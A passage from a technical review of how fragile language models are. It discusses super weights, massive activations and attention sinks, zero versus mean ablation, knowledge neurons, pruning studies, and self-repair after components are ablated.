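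All the models had candidate super weights, but only Qwen3 stopped writing coherent text when they were removed. Its three super weights were in experts 68, 92 and 82, the same three already identified as super experts. Removing the three weights is therefore enough to break this model, without removing entire experts. The three experts contain about 0.046% of the model's weights, while the three super weights are about one ten-billionth of the total.

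How damaged the model appeared again depended on the test. Without its super weights, Qwen3 answered questions with strings of asterisks or repeated fragments, but it still did better than guessing on a multiple-choice test. Ceramic had compared only the probabilities of the letters A to D, a method that can miss damage to free writing, as it did with OLMo-7B.

Ceramic suggests that Qwen3 is the exception because of how its training balanced usage across experts. Developers of mixture-of-experts models usually add a training penalty that stops the router from sending too many tokens to the same expert. According to Ceramic, Qwen3 applies this penalty over a very large batch of text at once, while the other models in the test apply it to small slices. An expert in Qwen3 can then specialize heavily as long as usage evens out overall. This is plausible, but one positive case among four models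 can't establish it, especially since the models differ in other ways. At least one of the others, Moonlight, was trained with a different algorithm, which Ceramic mentions as another possible reason for its lack of super weights.

The negative results are also weaker than the post's title implies. In the other three models, large spikes remained after the candidates were gone, but only at the input or only at the output of a down projection. The method can't trace such spikes to one weight, and Ceramic suspects they start elsewhere. A model could also have a critical expert without a critical weight, if that expert's function depends on several weights together.

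### Training the important weights alone

Subramanian and colleagues tried to teach language models efficiently by training only a few of their most important weights, but the models got worse. When they froze all of OLMo-1B except its 100 largest weights and trained those on ARC-Easy, accuracy fell from 60.7% to 25.3%, the level of guessing. Training up to 8,192 large weights gave the same result, as did including the weights next to them in the matrix. OLMo-7B failed in the same way.

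Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same down projections raised accuracy to 64.2%, so the small number of trained weights was not in itself the problem. LoRA, a common method that adjusts whole matrices through a small set of shared numbers, reached 66.9% when applied to the attention layers.

Subramanian and colleagues call the weights in these experiments super weights, but Yu and colleagues list only two for OLMo-1B. Nearly all of the 100 to 8,192 weights that Subramanian and colleagues trained were simply large, and their replication showed that large weights are often unimportant. The experiments can't separate the effect of changing the two true super weights from that of changing the others. The comparison with random weights also comes from a single run.

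Their explanation is that these weights work as fixed amplifiers, so changing them without adjusting the signals they receive breaks what the model has learned. The size of the changes supports this. Direct training altered the selected weights by 8% on average. Those weights were about 58 times as large as their neighbors, so the same absolute change would have been several times the value of a typical neighbor. The random weights could apparently change by that much without breaking the model. When a weight multiplies a very large activation, any error in the weight is magnified accordingly, so the weights a model most depends on may be among the worst to adjust alone.

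## Whether the critical components hold knowledge

Super weights, massive weights and super experts all help to produce massive activations, so whether these components hold knowledge depends largely on what massive activations do. If the activations carry information about the text to later layers, losing them destroys that information. If their values are the same whatever the text, the network may still need them to work, but they carry no information about the text.

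*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a value in the residual stream as massive if its size is over 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, a short sentence produces about 40,000 values at a given layer, and at most four of them are massive. The largest is about 2,600, while the median is 0.2. The massive values are always in coordinates 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and the first period or line break. They emerge in layer 2 and hardly change until layer 30.

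### How a value becomes massive

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced these values to one or two early feed-forward layers. For the neurons that matter there, the incoming weights in the gate and up projections point in nearly the same direction, $s$, and the non-linear function passes its input on almost unchanged. Since the layer multiplies the two results, each neuron roughly squares the match between the token and that direction, and an unusually large outgoing weight multiplies the square. Coordinate $k$ of the layer's output is then about

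$$y_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot x)^2$$

where $\lambda_k$ reflects the size of the weights involved. A token that matches $s$ ten times as well gets a value 100 times as large. The affected coordinates have different $\lambda_k$ but share almost the same $s$, so they become massive together and in a fixed ratio.

The first token matches $s$ because of its position. Tokens can attend only to themselves and to earlier tokens, so the first token attends only to itself, and the attention layer applies the same fixed transformation to it in every prompt. That transformation pushes it toward $s$. In seven Llama and Qwen models, over 98% of vocabulary items produced massive activations when they came first, but they rarely did so anywhere else. Periods and line breaks attend mostly to themselves in the early layers, so attention pushes them toward $s$ in a similar way. Near the end of the network,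 one or a few layers add values of the opposite sign that cancel the massive activations.

### How a massive activation creates an attention sink

For every token, an attention head computes a query, a key and a value, each of which is a list of numbers. It compares the token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier tokens, then turns the resulting scores into shares of attention that add up to 1. The head's output is the average of the values, weighted by these shares. An attention sink is a token that receives a large share from many other tokens although it has little relevant content.

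Before each attention layer, the model normalizes every token's list $x$ of $d$ numbers by dividing it by its overall size:

$$\tilde{x} = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{x}{\lVert x \rVert}$$

In LLaMA2-7B, $d$ is 4,096 and the two largest massive activations average about 2,557 and −1,507. Normalization turns them into about 55 and −32, while an ordinary value of 0.2 becomes 0.004. Shrinking the ordinary values this much practically erases whatever distinguished one first word from another. Normalization also hides small changes in the massive values. If both grow by 5%, so does the overall size of the list, and the normalized values stay the same.

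A nearly constant list produces a nearly constant key. In some heads, this key fits the queries of other tokens better than ordinary keys do. Suppose the sink's key scores 1 and the keys of 99 other tokens each score −5. Attention shares are proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$, so the sink receives about 80% of the attention.

An attention head may need a sink because its attention shares must add up to 1 even when no earlier token is useful. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes an account in which the sink absorbs surplus attention and contributes nothing to the output. Sun, Chen and colleagues found instead that the sinks in LLaMA2-7B make nearly the same contribution for every token and input. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) calls this a fixed bias, a constant that the model adds regardless of the input. On either account, the sink passes on almost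 no information about the text.

The order of events fits the idea that massive activations create sinks. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that massive activations appeared two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before in Pythia and in the same layer in Llama. But sinks can also form without massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models with different normalization that had sinks and only small peaks in activity.

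*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) takes a more favorable view of sinks, concluding that they "encode beneficial signals". Removing them completely made a model worse, while weakening them moderately made it better. But removal would also hurt the model if sinks supplied only a useful constant. The improvement from weakening them suggests that the first token could carry more useful information if it were less rigid, but does not show that it already carries such information.

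### Zeros and averages

Sun, Chen and colleagues tested whether the values of massive activations matter as information. They replaced the values at the layer where these activations first appear with either zeros or their averages over 100 other texts, and ran the rest of the model as usual.

| | Perplexity, LLaMA2-7B | Accuracy, LLaMA2-7B | Perplexity, LLaMA2-13B | Accuracy, LLaMA2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
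| Intact | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to average | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

The averages come from other texts, so they can't contain information about the text the model is reading. The massive values vary a little, with a standard deviation of about 5.5% of the average for the largest one in LLaMA2-7B and about 1% in LLaMA2-13B. Replacing them with averages removes this variation, but accuracy fell by only one or two hundredths of a percentage point.

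As another control, the researchers zeroed the same number of median-sized values and saw no loss. This is weaker evidence, because changing 0.2 to zero is a far smaller disturbance than changing 2,557 to zero.

In LLaMA2-7B, the test left later layers with information about where the first period was, because the averages were placed wherever the massive activations had been. But the result was the same in LLaMA2-13B, which has massive activations only at the first token, whose position never changes.

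Four constants at 16 bits each also take up only 64 bits, as much as eight letters of plain text, so they can hold very little knowledge. LLaMA2-7B loses 32 percentage points of accuracy without them, but the knowledge behind that accuracy must be stored elsewhere, and the model needs the constants to use it. A constant can still reflect something general that a model has learned. For example, *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) mentions evidence that unusually large coordinates in the last layer give frequent words a constant boost. That boost reflects word frequency in English as a whole, which doesn't help a model tell France from Brazil.

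Nearly all the harm from zeroing these values is what Li and Janson call spoofing, rather than deletion. The harm is still real, because a fault that set the values to zero would do just as much damage. Replacing a component's values with their averages is a better way to test whether it carries information, but zeroing them better tests whether the model survives losing the component.

The results were similar for CLIP ViT-L, a transformer that processes images. Zeroing its two largest massive activations lowered accuracy significantly, but setting them to their averages made a negligible difference. Some image transformers have registers, extra tokens that don't correspond to any part of the image. In the largest such model that Sun, Chen and colleagues examined, one register held the massive activations. When they replaced every register value in every layer with its average, accuracy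 stayed at 87.0%, and in three smaller models it changed by at most 0.2 percentage points.

### Models that can do without them

Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, extended the comparison to 18 models. One of them, OLMo-2, had no massive activations. In the other 17, averages left perplexity almost unchanged, but the effect of zeros differed enormously:

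| Model | Intact | Set to zero | Set to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | $2.76 \times 10^{24}$ | 6.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 102 | 8.05 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

Six of the 17 models collapsed. Three got between 10 and 25 times worse, and the perplexity of the remaining eight rose by 11% at most. Some models can therefore do without values thousands of times larger than the rest, so the finding that massive activations are nearly constant holds up much better than the finding that models can't work without them.

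Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models would collapse. Models whose massive activations rise abruptly, stay level and then fall abruptly tended to degrade most, but Gemma-7B, which doesn't follow that pattern, degraded more than any other model.

In Gemma-7B, the same weights can also be vulnerable with one kind of input and not with another. Like both Gemma-2 models, it has massive activations only when the text opens with the special starting marker. Leaving out the marker doesn't solve the problem, though, because it makes all the Gemma models worse at predicting text.

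In Falcon-7B and two Gemma-3 models, Owen and colleagues found that massive activations also appear at the ordinary words "polished", "mass" and "cold". The positions of these activations may therefore carry some information about the text there, even if their values do not.

### What a constant can do for a network

Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, suggest that a large constant makes a network less sensitive to small changes in its input. Many neurons switch on when their total input $w \cdot x + b$ rises above zero. The distance between a token's list $x$ and this switching point is

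$$\frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

If one coordinate of $x$ is always 100 and its weight is 0.5, it adds 50 to the neuron's total, so a small change elsewhere can't flip the neuron. Without that 50, the total may be close to zero, and the same small change may flip the neuron.

They tested this by attacking a small GPT model, trained on Shakespeare, with slight changes to its input. The intact model kept 59.4% of its predictions under attack. Setting the four largest activations to zero reduced this to 2.0%, and reduced accuracy without any attack from 63.5% to 26.0%. Zeroing four random activations changed little. A vision transformer and Pythia-160M showed the same pattern, with smaller drops.

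If this explanation is right, massive activations make a network more robust to altered inputs but more brittle when a component fails. However, the comparison only replaced the values with zeros, so the losses may be another case of spoofing. Replacing the values with their averages would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Whether critical neurons are different

Qin and colleagues argue that their critical neurons are "functionally critical components" and not merely outliers in scale. Their main evidence is a test of numerical precision. Computers store each number with a limited number of digits, and the common 16-bit format can't represent values beyond about 65,000. Owen and colleagues note that massive activations in Gemma-3 exceeded this limit and became infinite.

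Qin and colleagues repeated their ablations with 16, 32 and 64 bits per number. In each of three models, perplexity rose by almost the same amount at all three precisions, and no infinite or undefined values appeared. This rules out rounding and overflow as causes of the collapse. It can't rule out a constant signal, because a constant of 2,557 has the same value at 64 bits and setting it to zero removes just as much.

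They also report that masking the neurons did not change the "RMSNorm values" (RMSNorm is the normalization step described above) at all in any layer. If these values measure the overall size of each list after normalization, the result is not very informative, because normalization gives every list the same size. In another test, they removed the normalization from one layer at a time, and the masked model still collapsed. They attribute the collapse to lost "semantic information", but neither test measured whether the neurons carried any.

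Replacing the neurons' activity with its average would have tested this, and neither the main experiments nor the appendices include such a control. The closest is an experiment that multiplied the activity of the critical neurons by a fixed factor:

| Factor | Perplexity, Llama-3.3-70B | Perplexity, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (intact) | 5.54 | 7.97 |
| 0.5 | 6.09 | 9.91 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 | 11,940 |
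| 0 | 3,850,230 | 21,948 |
| −1 | 25.8 | 126 |

Multiplying the neurons' activity by any factor other than zero preserves the information in principle, because dividing by that factor recovers the original activity. Yet a factor of 0.3 disabled both models, while reversing the sign of the activity without changing its size did much less harm. The size of the signal therefore matters a great deal, as one would expect if the neurons supply a large constant. But the neurons could still carry information that later layers fail to use when the signal is too weak.

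The noise-based ranking used to find the neurons also favors large values. If the noise prevents a massive activation from forming, activity drops by thousands of units and the neuron moves to the top of the ranking, even if the activation is constant on all normal text.

The best evidence against the idea that the critical neurons simply have the largest values is that ranking neurons by the size of their activity failed to find them. But the ranking might have missed such neurons if it averaged activity over many tokens, because a value of 2,500 at one token out of 1,000 adds only 2.5 to the average. Qin and colleagues leave a possible connection with attention sinks to future research.

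### Neurons tied to particular facts

The components with the strongest claim to hold knowledge are so-called knowledge neurons. Dai and colleagues looked for them in BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. They gave it a sentence with the answer missing, such as the name of a country's capital. They then raised one neuron's activity from zero to its normal level $a$ and added up the resulting changes in the probability $P$ of the right answer:

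$$\text{score} = a\int_0^1 P'(\alpha a)\,d\alpha = P(a) - P(0)$$

Suppressing the neurons that scored highly across several wordings of the same fact lowered the probability of the right answer by about 29% on average. That is a substantial loss for one fact, but far smaller than the collapse that follows the loss of a critical set.

The score equals the probability lost by zeroing the neuron. A neuron that supplies an essential constant would therefore score highly for every fact. To show that a neuron is tied to one fact, researchers need to check that the model still recalls unrelated facts when that neuron is zeroed.

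Another check would be to replace a component's activity with its average instead of with zero. Suppose a neuron has an activity of 10 when the question is about France and 0 for 999 other questions. Its average is 0.01, so replacing its activity with the average harms the answer about France almost as much as zeroing it. Replacing a massive activation with its average does no harm. We would expect a large loss under both replacements if a component carries information about a particular fact.

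Relation-specific neurons would serve a whole class of facts, such as which company makes a given product. Researchers can look for them by comparing neurons' activity on questions about one relation with their activity on other questions. They can then switch those neurons off and check whether this harms recall of new facts of the same kind more than recall of unrelated facts. Such neurons would resemble the unit in AlexNet whose removal mainly affected recognition of places with beds. Qin and colleagues cite similar work on neurons for private information, particular languages and sentence structure.

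Even a selective loss doesn't prove that a neuron stores a fact. For example, a neuron might make the word "Paris" more likely in any sentence about travel or fashion. Switching it off would make the model less likely to answer "Paris" when asked for France's capital, and turning it up would make that answer more likely, even though the neuron stores nothing about the relation between France and Paris. A good test would also measure whether the model can name the country whose capital is Paris, and whether it still writes normally about Paris in other contexts.

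*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) criticizes the thesis more broadly, calling it "at best, an oversimplification". It reports that methods for editing facts can also edit certain linguistic phenomena, so a successful edit is not specific evidence of stored facts. The paper accepts that feed-forward weights may store complex patterns with recognizable meaning or grammar, but denies that these patterns amount to knowledge. It argues that explaining how a model produces a fact also requires studying attention and how the layers work together.

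This criticism weakens the case that single neurons hold facts, but it doesn't show that feed-forward layers contain no factual information. A fact may depend on patterns across many neurons and on the attention heads that retrieve them. In that case, ablating a few neurons could make the fact harder for the model to produce without erasing it.

### Failure without lost knowledge

The known critical components and the known fact-related neurons therefore seem to be largely different. Removing massive activations can disable a whole model, but these activations carry almost no information about the input. Knowledge neurons are more specific, and removing a few of them mostly affects particular answers.

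Ceramic suggests that an expert could become critical because it holds knowledge that no other expert has. Super experts may be critical for a different reason, since they operate in the layers where massive activations form. An expert like Mixtral's, which handles the same starting marker in every text, could be essential without holding much knowledge about any subject.

The second premise of the argument, that the critical components hold knowledge, is therefore doubtful for the best-studied cases. But these models are still brittle. LLaMA2-7B fails when it loses four values, and it makes no difference to a user whether the model has lost its knowledge or lost access to it.

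Whether the critical components hold knowledge matters for repairing the model. Setting the four values to their averages restores performance without retraining. Losing the weight that produces a massive activation is harder to undo. When Llama-7B lost its super weight, restoring the activation alone recovered less than half of the lost accuracy.

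## What pruning and self-repair show about spare capacity

Losing a critical component is fatal only if nothing else can take over its work, and the argument's third premise is that nothing else can. Pruning doesn't necessarily contradict this premise. A network that still works after losing half its parts must have had plenty to spare, but those spare parts may not be able to do the work of a critical one.

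### What a pruned network proves

Suppose three networks have 100 components each. In the first, ten components each do 9% of the work, and the other 90 share the remaining 10% equally. In the second, the components are interchangeable, and any 50 can do all the work. In the third, the work consists of ten equal jobs, either of two components can do each job, and the other 80 components do nothing. The table shows how much work each network can still do after losing half its components.

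| | Least important half deleted | Random half deleted (average) | Most important half deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | 94% | 50% | 6% |
| Interchangeable | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ten jobs with one backup each | 100% | about 75% | 0% |

All three networks survive losing the least important half of their components, which is the test pruning normally applies. Passing this test is consistent with both concentration and redundancy. The networks differ only when we delete components at random or delete the important ones.

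In the third network, removing any one of the 100 components would cause no measurable loss, so a ranking based on single removals couldn't separate the 20 working components from the 80 idle ones. The same problem arises with the four critical neurons in Llama-3.2-1B.

A network with no substitute ready when a part fails may still learn one through retraining. Results after retraining therefore show what the remaining parts can relearn, which matters for repair but doesn't help a user whose model has just broken.

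### Deleting weights

Magnitude pruning, the oldest simple method, deletes the smallest weights. *Thanos* (2025), which introduces a newer method, notes that magnitude pruning worked very well on smaller networks but significantly degrades large language models when it removes a large share of their weights. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* instead scores each weight by its size times the typical activity of its input. Removing half the weights of LLaMA-7B this way, without retraining, raised perplexity from 5.68 to 7.26. Removing half by size alone raised it to 17.29. Both methods removed the same number of weights, so the difference comes entirely from which weights they removed.

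Random deletion is a better test of redundancy, and *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) uses it as a control. The main experiment deleted weights that scored highly for producing harmful answers, and the models became much less harmful. The control deleted the same number of weights from each module, chosen at random but with the same distribution of sizes. Three such random draws had almost no effect on harmfulness or general ability. Most weights therefore seem dispensable in small numbers, but if a few weights are critical, a small random sample will usually miss them, as it would in the concentrated network above.

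Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, deliberately looked for important weights. They scored each weight $\theta_i$ by

$$s_i = -\theta_i\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta_i}$$

where $\ell$ is the model's error and the derivative is how steeply the error changes with the weight. The score estimates how much the error would rise if the weight became zero, assuming that the slope stayed the same all the way.

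Zeroing about 1,500 of the roughly three billion weights in LLaMA3.2-3B, or one in two million, brought its scores on most of the coding, math and commonsense tests close to zero. After losing 8,000 weights, Qwen3-4B answered a math problem by repeating the name "Greg". The model still solved the problem when Datta and colleagues removed the same number of weights chosen by size alone or by slope alone.

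Removing the weights with the most negative scores should have reduced the error, but doing so ruined the models too. The score is a reliable estimate only for small changes, and zeroing thousands of weights at once is a large change, so the score can identify sensitive weights without correctly predicting the effect of removing them. Most of the chosen weights were also in the last layers, far from the early blocks where super weights occur, so a model may have more than one vulnerable region. These experiments tested the models immediately after the damage, so they don't show whether retraining would have helped.

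### Deleting neurons and attention heads

Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, ran all three of the tests in the table of imaginary networks, although with smaller fractions than half. They used versions of Qwen2.5 specialized for math or code, and ranked the neurons in each feed-forward layer by comparing their activity on the specialty with their activity on general questions and conversation. They then physically removed neurons from every layer. These are the accuracies after they removed the least relevant ones:

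| Share of neurons removed | Math, 7B | Math, 1.5B | Code, 7B | Code, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 84.0% | 85.4% | 62.8% |
| About 10% | 92.2% | 82.1% | 79.3% | 45.1% |
| About 20% | 85.7% | 68.9% | 65.9% | 32.9% |
| About 35% | 57.9% | 22.4% | 43.3% | 6.7% |
| About 35%, then retrained | 73.8% | 51.3% | 68.3% | 31.1% |

The larger models had more spare capacity, but even the least relevant neurons contributed something. Removing neurons at random did more damage than removing the least relevant ones at every pruning level, although Siam and colleagues tried only two random selections. Removing the most relevant 5% or so of neurons brought the models close to failure, and removing about 10% reduced their accuracy to zero.

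This looks like the concentrated network, but the loss was fairly specific. Even after the models could no longer do math or write code, their answers to general questions and their conversation stayed relatively close to the original. The way the neurons were ranked makes this likely. A neuron that every task needs, such as one that feeds a massive activation, may be equally active on all of them. Its score would then be near zero, so it would be among neither the first nor the last neurons removed. We can therefore conclude from the experiment that the neurons specific to a skill have no immediate substitute, but we can conclude little about neurons that the whole model depends on. Siam and colleagues report retraining only models that had lost their least relevant neurons, so we don't know whether the models could have relearned math without the neurons most specific to it.

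Early work on attention heads made most of them seem unnecessary. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed a large percentage of heads from trained transformers without much loss, and reduced some layers to a single head, although they removed the heads that seemed least important.

*Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (2026) compares the effects of removing heads and removing neurons on a task where the model must complete a sentence with the right one of two names. Accuracy was 47.9% with the smallest 70% of heads removed, and 17.7% with only the smallest 30% of neurons removed. If a right answer only requires preferring one name to the other, the first figure is close to chance and the second is far below it. This fits the paper's terms for the two failures, "zeroing" and "inversion", because a model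 with no preference between the names would guess, whereas one that scores 17.7% usually prefers the wrong name.

Removing the smallest heads was also a poor way to spare the important ones, because the smallest heads included a disproportionate number of the late heads that deliver the answer in this task. Random removal also hit earlier heads, including some that supply information to the surviving late heads. The contribution of the backup heads, which normally help when the main ones fail, then reversed direction. A backup offers little protection if the fault also reaches earlier parts that both it and the component it replaces rely on.

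### Why a network can lose a whole layer

Transformers can often work without an entire layer, even though some fail without one particular weight. This is because each layer only adds to the residual stream, so if the missing layer would have added little, the next one receives almost the same input. In a network without residual connections, each layer's output replaces its input, so deleting a layer gives the next one input in a format it wasn't trained on.

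Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) tested this difference on image classifiers in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*. They deleted one layer at a time, without retraining. Deleting any layer from VGG, which has no skip connections, reduced its accuracy to chance. In a residual network with 110 layers, deleting almost any block had little effect on the error. The exceptions were the few blocks that reduce the image's resolution, where the next block needs an input of a different shape.

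They explain this by counting the routes through the network. If the input is $x$ and two blocks add $f_1$ and $f_2$ to it in turn, the output is

$$x + f_1(x) + f_2\big(x + f_1(x)\big)$$

so a signal can pass through both blocks, through either one, or through neither. That makes four routes, and $n$ blocks make $2^n$. The 110-layer network has 54 blocks, and deleting one of them still leaves half of its $2^{54}$ routes.

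Counting routes can overstate how much of the network survives or fails, because some routes matter more than others. Deleting ten blocks leaves only one route in 1,024, but Veit and colleagues found that the error rose gradually as they deleted more blocks. They concluded that the network relies mostly on relatively short routes. Another reading is that most blocks make only small changes, in which case surviving the loss of a block is evidence that the block contributed little, rather than that another route replaced it.

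Residual connections don't protect a network from losing a block that makes a large change. In *Shortened LLaMA*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) removed single blocks from language models. Several barely mattered, but removing the first or last blocks caused serious damage. Rankings based on the size of the weights or the slope of the error wrongly rated the early blocks as unimportant, so Kim and colleagues had to protect the first four and last two blocks by hand when they used such rankings. Super weights also occur in these early blocks.

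A layer's importance also depends on the task. D K, Fischer and Biemann (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Overparameterized Text Encoders*, converted four language models into text encoders, which summarize a passage as a list of numbers so that a search engine can compare it with others. They cut off the last layers and trained the rest for 1,000 steps. Removing 30% of the layers made almost no difference, and removing 80% lowered their best model's score from 64.9 to 59.8. They argue that the last layers mainly turn the model's representation of a text into a prediction of the next token, which an encoder doesn't need. They also describe earlier work in which Gromov and colleagues removed up to half the layers of language models with little effect on question answering. Gromov and colleagues kept the final layer and relied on brief retraining to "heal" the model.

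### Easy tests and hard tests

Whether a pruned model seems to have kept its abilities depends a great deal on the test. Kim and colleagues removed whole blocks from Vicuna-7B and tried two kinds of retraining. The light version used LoRA, and the full version updated every remaining weight on a large body of text. They measured perplexity and average accuracy on seven multiple-choice tests of common sense:

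| Share of weights removed | Perplexity, light retraining | Perplexity, full retraining | Accuracy, light retraining | Accuracy, full retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18.8 | 14.3 | 60.7% | 61.5% |
| 45% | 37.0 | 16.0 | 47.0% | 57.1% |
| 60% | 68.9 | 17.1 | 40.1% | 55.0% |
| 80% | 1,002 | 20.5 | 37.1% | 49.2% |

The intact model had a perplexity of 17.1 and an accuracy of 65.9%. After pruning removed 60% of its weights and it was fully retrained, its perplexity was again 17.1, but its accuracy was 11 points lower. Part of the recovery in perplexity probably comes from the retraining text, because Vicuna is tuned for conversation and more training on ordinary prose would improve its predictions of such prose even without pruning. The model that lost 80% of its weights and had only light retraining scored close to what guessing would achieve on these seven tests, about 36%.

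Narrowing a model's blocks gave similar results to removing whole blocks. In one version of LLaMA-7B with about 35% of its weights removed, the narrowed blocks kept 18 of their 32 attention heads and 6,054 of their 11,008 hidden neurons. After light retraining, accuracy was 55.5%, compared with 66.3% for the intact model. Removing 11 of the 32 blocks instead gave about the same accuracy.

Pruned models lose much more performance on tests that require them to write out a solution than on multiple-choice tests. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed a quarter of the layers from several models and retrained the pruned models on answers written by the intact versions. Llama-3.1-8B recovered about 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests but only 63.4% on generative tests.

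To give the pruned models the best chance on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, they then retrained all of the models' weights on problems from the same source. Llama rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, but the intact model scored 79.3%. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 2.1% to 65.2%, compared with 89.4% intact. Mistral-7B reached 11.3%, compared with 46.1% intact.

These models could still write fluently, but they made arithmetic errors. One pruned model correctly worked out that Gary has 32 chickens, then multiplied 32 by 6 and got 364 instead of 192. To isolate arithmetic, Shrestha and colleagues asked for the single digit that answers questions such as "What is (7 + 5) − 6?" Guessing would score 10%. After losing a quarter of their layers, three models averaged 29%, and retraining recovered only part of the loss. Pruning damaged code in a similar way, leaving unclosed parentheses and undefined variables.

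The effects of removing a single layer also varied. Removing some early layers in Qwen or some deep ones in Llama made little difference. Removing others sharply reduced performance in math and coding, while the quality of news summaries barely changed. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) removed layers from a related Llama model and tested it on multiple-choice math questions. Removing early layers lowered scores by at most about six percentage points, and removing middle layers also lowered them. Fewer layers affected scores on a commonsense test. The multiple-choice format may again explain why the math losses were much smaller than those on GSM8K.

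More retraining doesn't necessarily close the gap. Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth, a publicly available model, was made by removing half of Llama's layers and training the rest on about 94 billion tokens to imitate the intact model. It answered 13% of the single-digit questions, compared with 58% for the intact Llama. Its developers report much better results after further training on math, code and instructions, and Shrestha and colleagues don't claim that recovery is impossible. A damaged model may be able to relearn the missing function, but only with more training than most users could do after a fault.

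### Compensation without retraining

Pruned networks mostly recover through training, whereas self-repair is immediate. *The Hydra Effect* reports that ablating one attention layer caused another to compensate. Most ablations affected only a small number of later layers. The effect appeared in models trained without dropout, so it isn't simply a result of training with parts of the network randomly disabled.

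Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the effect in individual attention heads and in ordinary text, using models from Pythia-160M up to Llama-7B. They replaced a head's output with its output on another text. They then compared the head's direct effect $D$, which is how much its own output raises the score of the right token, with $\Delta$, the actual change in that score when the head is gone. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) writes the relation as

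$$\Delta \approx -D + R$$

where $R$ is the self-repair. Suppose a head adds 2 points to the score of the right token, but the score falls by only 0.8 when we remove the head. Then later components made up 1.2 points, or 60% of the loss. If the score rose by 0.3 instead, they overcorrected. If it fell by 2.5, then $R$ is −0.5, which means that removing the head also disrupted components that rely on it. Rushing and Nanda found this kind of breakage in early layers, whose output many later components read.

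An ordinary ablation measures only the 0.8. That is the correct figure for the effect of a single fault, but it is less than half of what the head contributes, and it doesn't show what would happen if a second fault disabled whatever compensated for the first.

Rushing and Nanda found that self-repair did not fully restore a head's direct effect on average. The amount of repair varied greatly from prompt to prompt, and sometimes the model overcorrected. An average repair of 50% could therefore mean that the model recovers half the loss every time, or that it recovers fully on half the prompts and not at all on the others. In the second case, errors would be hard to trace because the model would often seem fine.

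Repair is incomplete partly because much of it doesn't replace what was lost. Rushing and Nanda identify two mechanisms, and neither needs a spare component that can do the missing head's job. The first is normalization, which divides the residual stream by its overall size. Suppose the stream has two perpendicular parts with lengths 8 and 6, so its total length is 10. If the second part disappears, the total falls to 8, and normalization makes the first part 10/8, or 1.25, times as large as before. If the first part favored the right answer by 4 points, it now favors it by 5. The model's output becomes more confident without any new evidence for the answer. Rushing and Nanda attribute a substantial share of self-repair, possibly 30%, to this rescaling.

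The second mechanism is "anti-erasure". Some late components normally lower the score of the model's leading answer, and *The Hydra Effect* found feed-forward layers that do this. Suppose a head adds 3 points to an answer, the rest of the model adds 2, and a late layer responds by subtracting 1, for a total of 4. Without the head, the late layer may subtract nothing, so the total is 2. The answer loses 2 points instead of 3 because the late layer stopped subtracting, not because another component did the head's work.

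*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) takes this idea further, arguing that the opposition is already present in the intact model and that researchers mistake its release for a response to damage. In the name-completion task, all seven heads that followed the paper's predicted relation were counterweights of this kind. The paper also cites Oskin's finding that, across 18 models, the components opposing the predicted token had a median of seven times the total effect of those supporting it. If opposition is that common, removing almost any strong contributor could release some of it.

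The same task does have real backups, however. When researchers ablate the heads that normally supply the name, other heads that had contributed little become active. Because this substitution happens alongside a drop in opposition from other heads, a measured repair of 60% could come mostly from either effect or from a mixture of both.

Released opposition may also help explain why models trained without dropout repair themselves, even though ordinary training doesn't reward backups. A late layer that tempers overconfident predictions could be useful on every text, and it would produce apparent repair as a side effect. Consistent with this, *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* reports that one head's self-repair increased steadily as researchers fine-tuned the model on the name task, up to a point where its behavior changed abruptly. The fine-tuning did not train the model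 to withstand damage.

Self-repair offers little comfort about super weights and critical neuron sets, because the models that lost them collapsed despite any compensation.

### Any fifth of a layer

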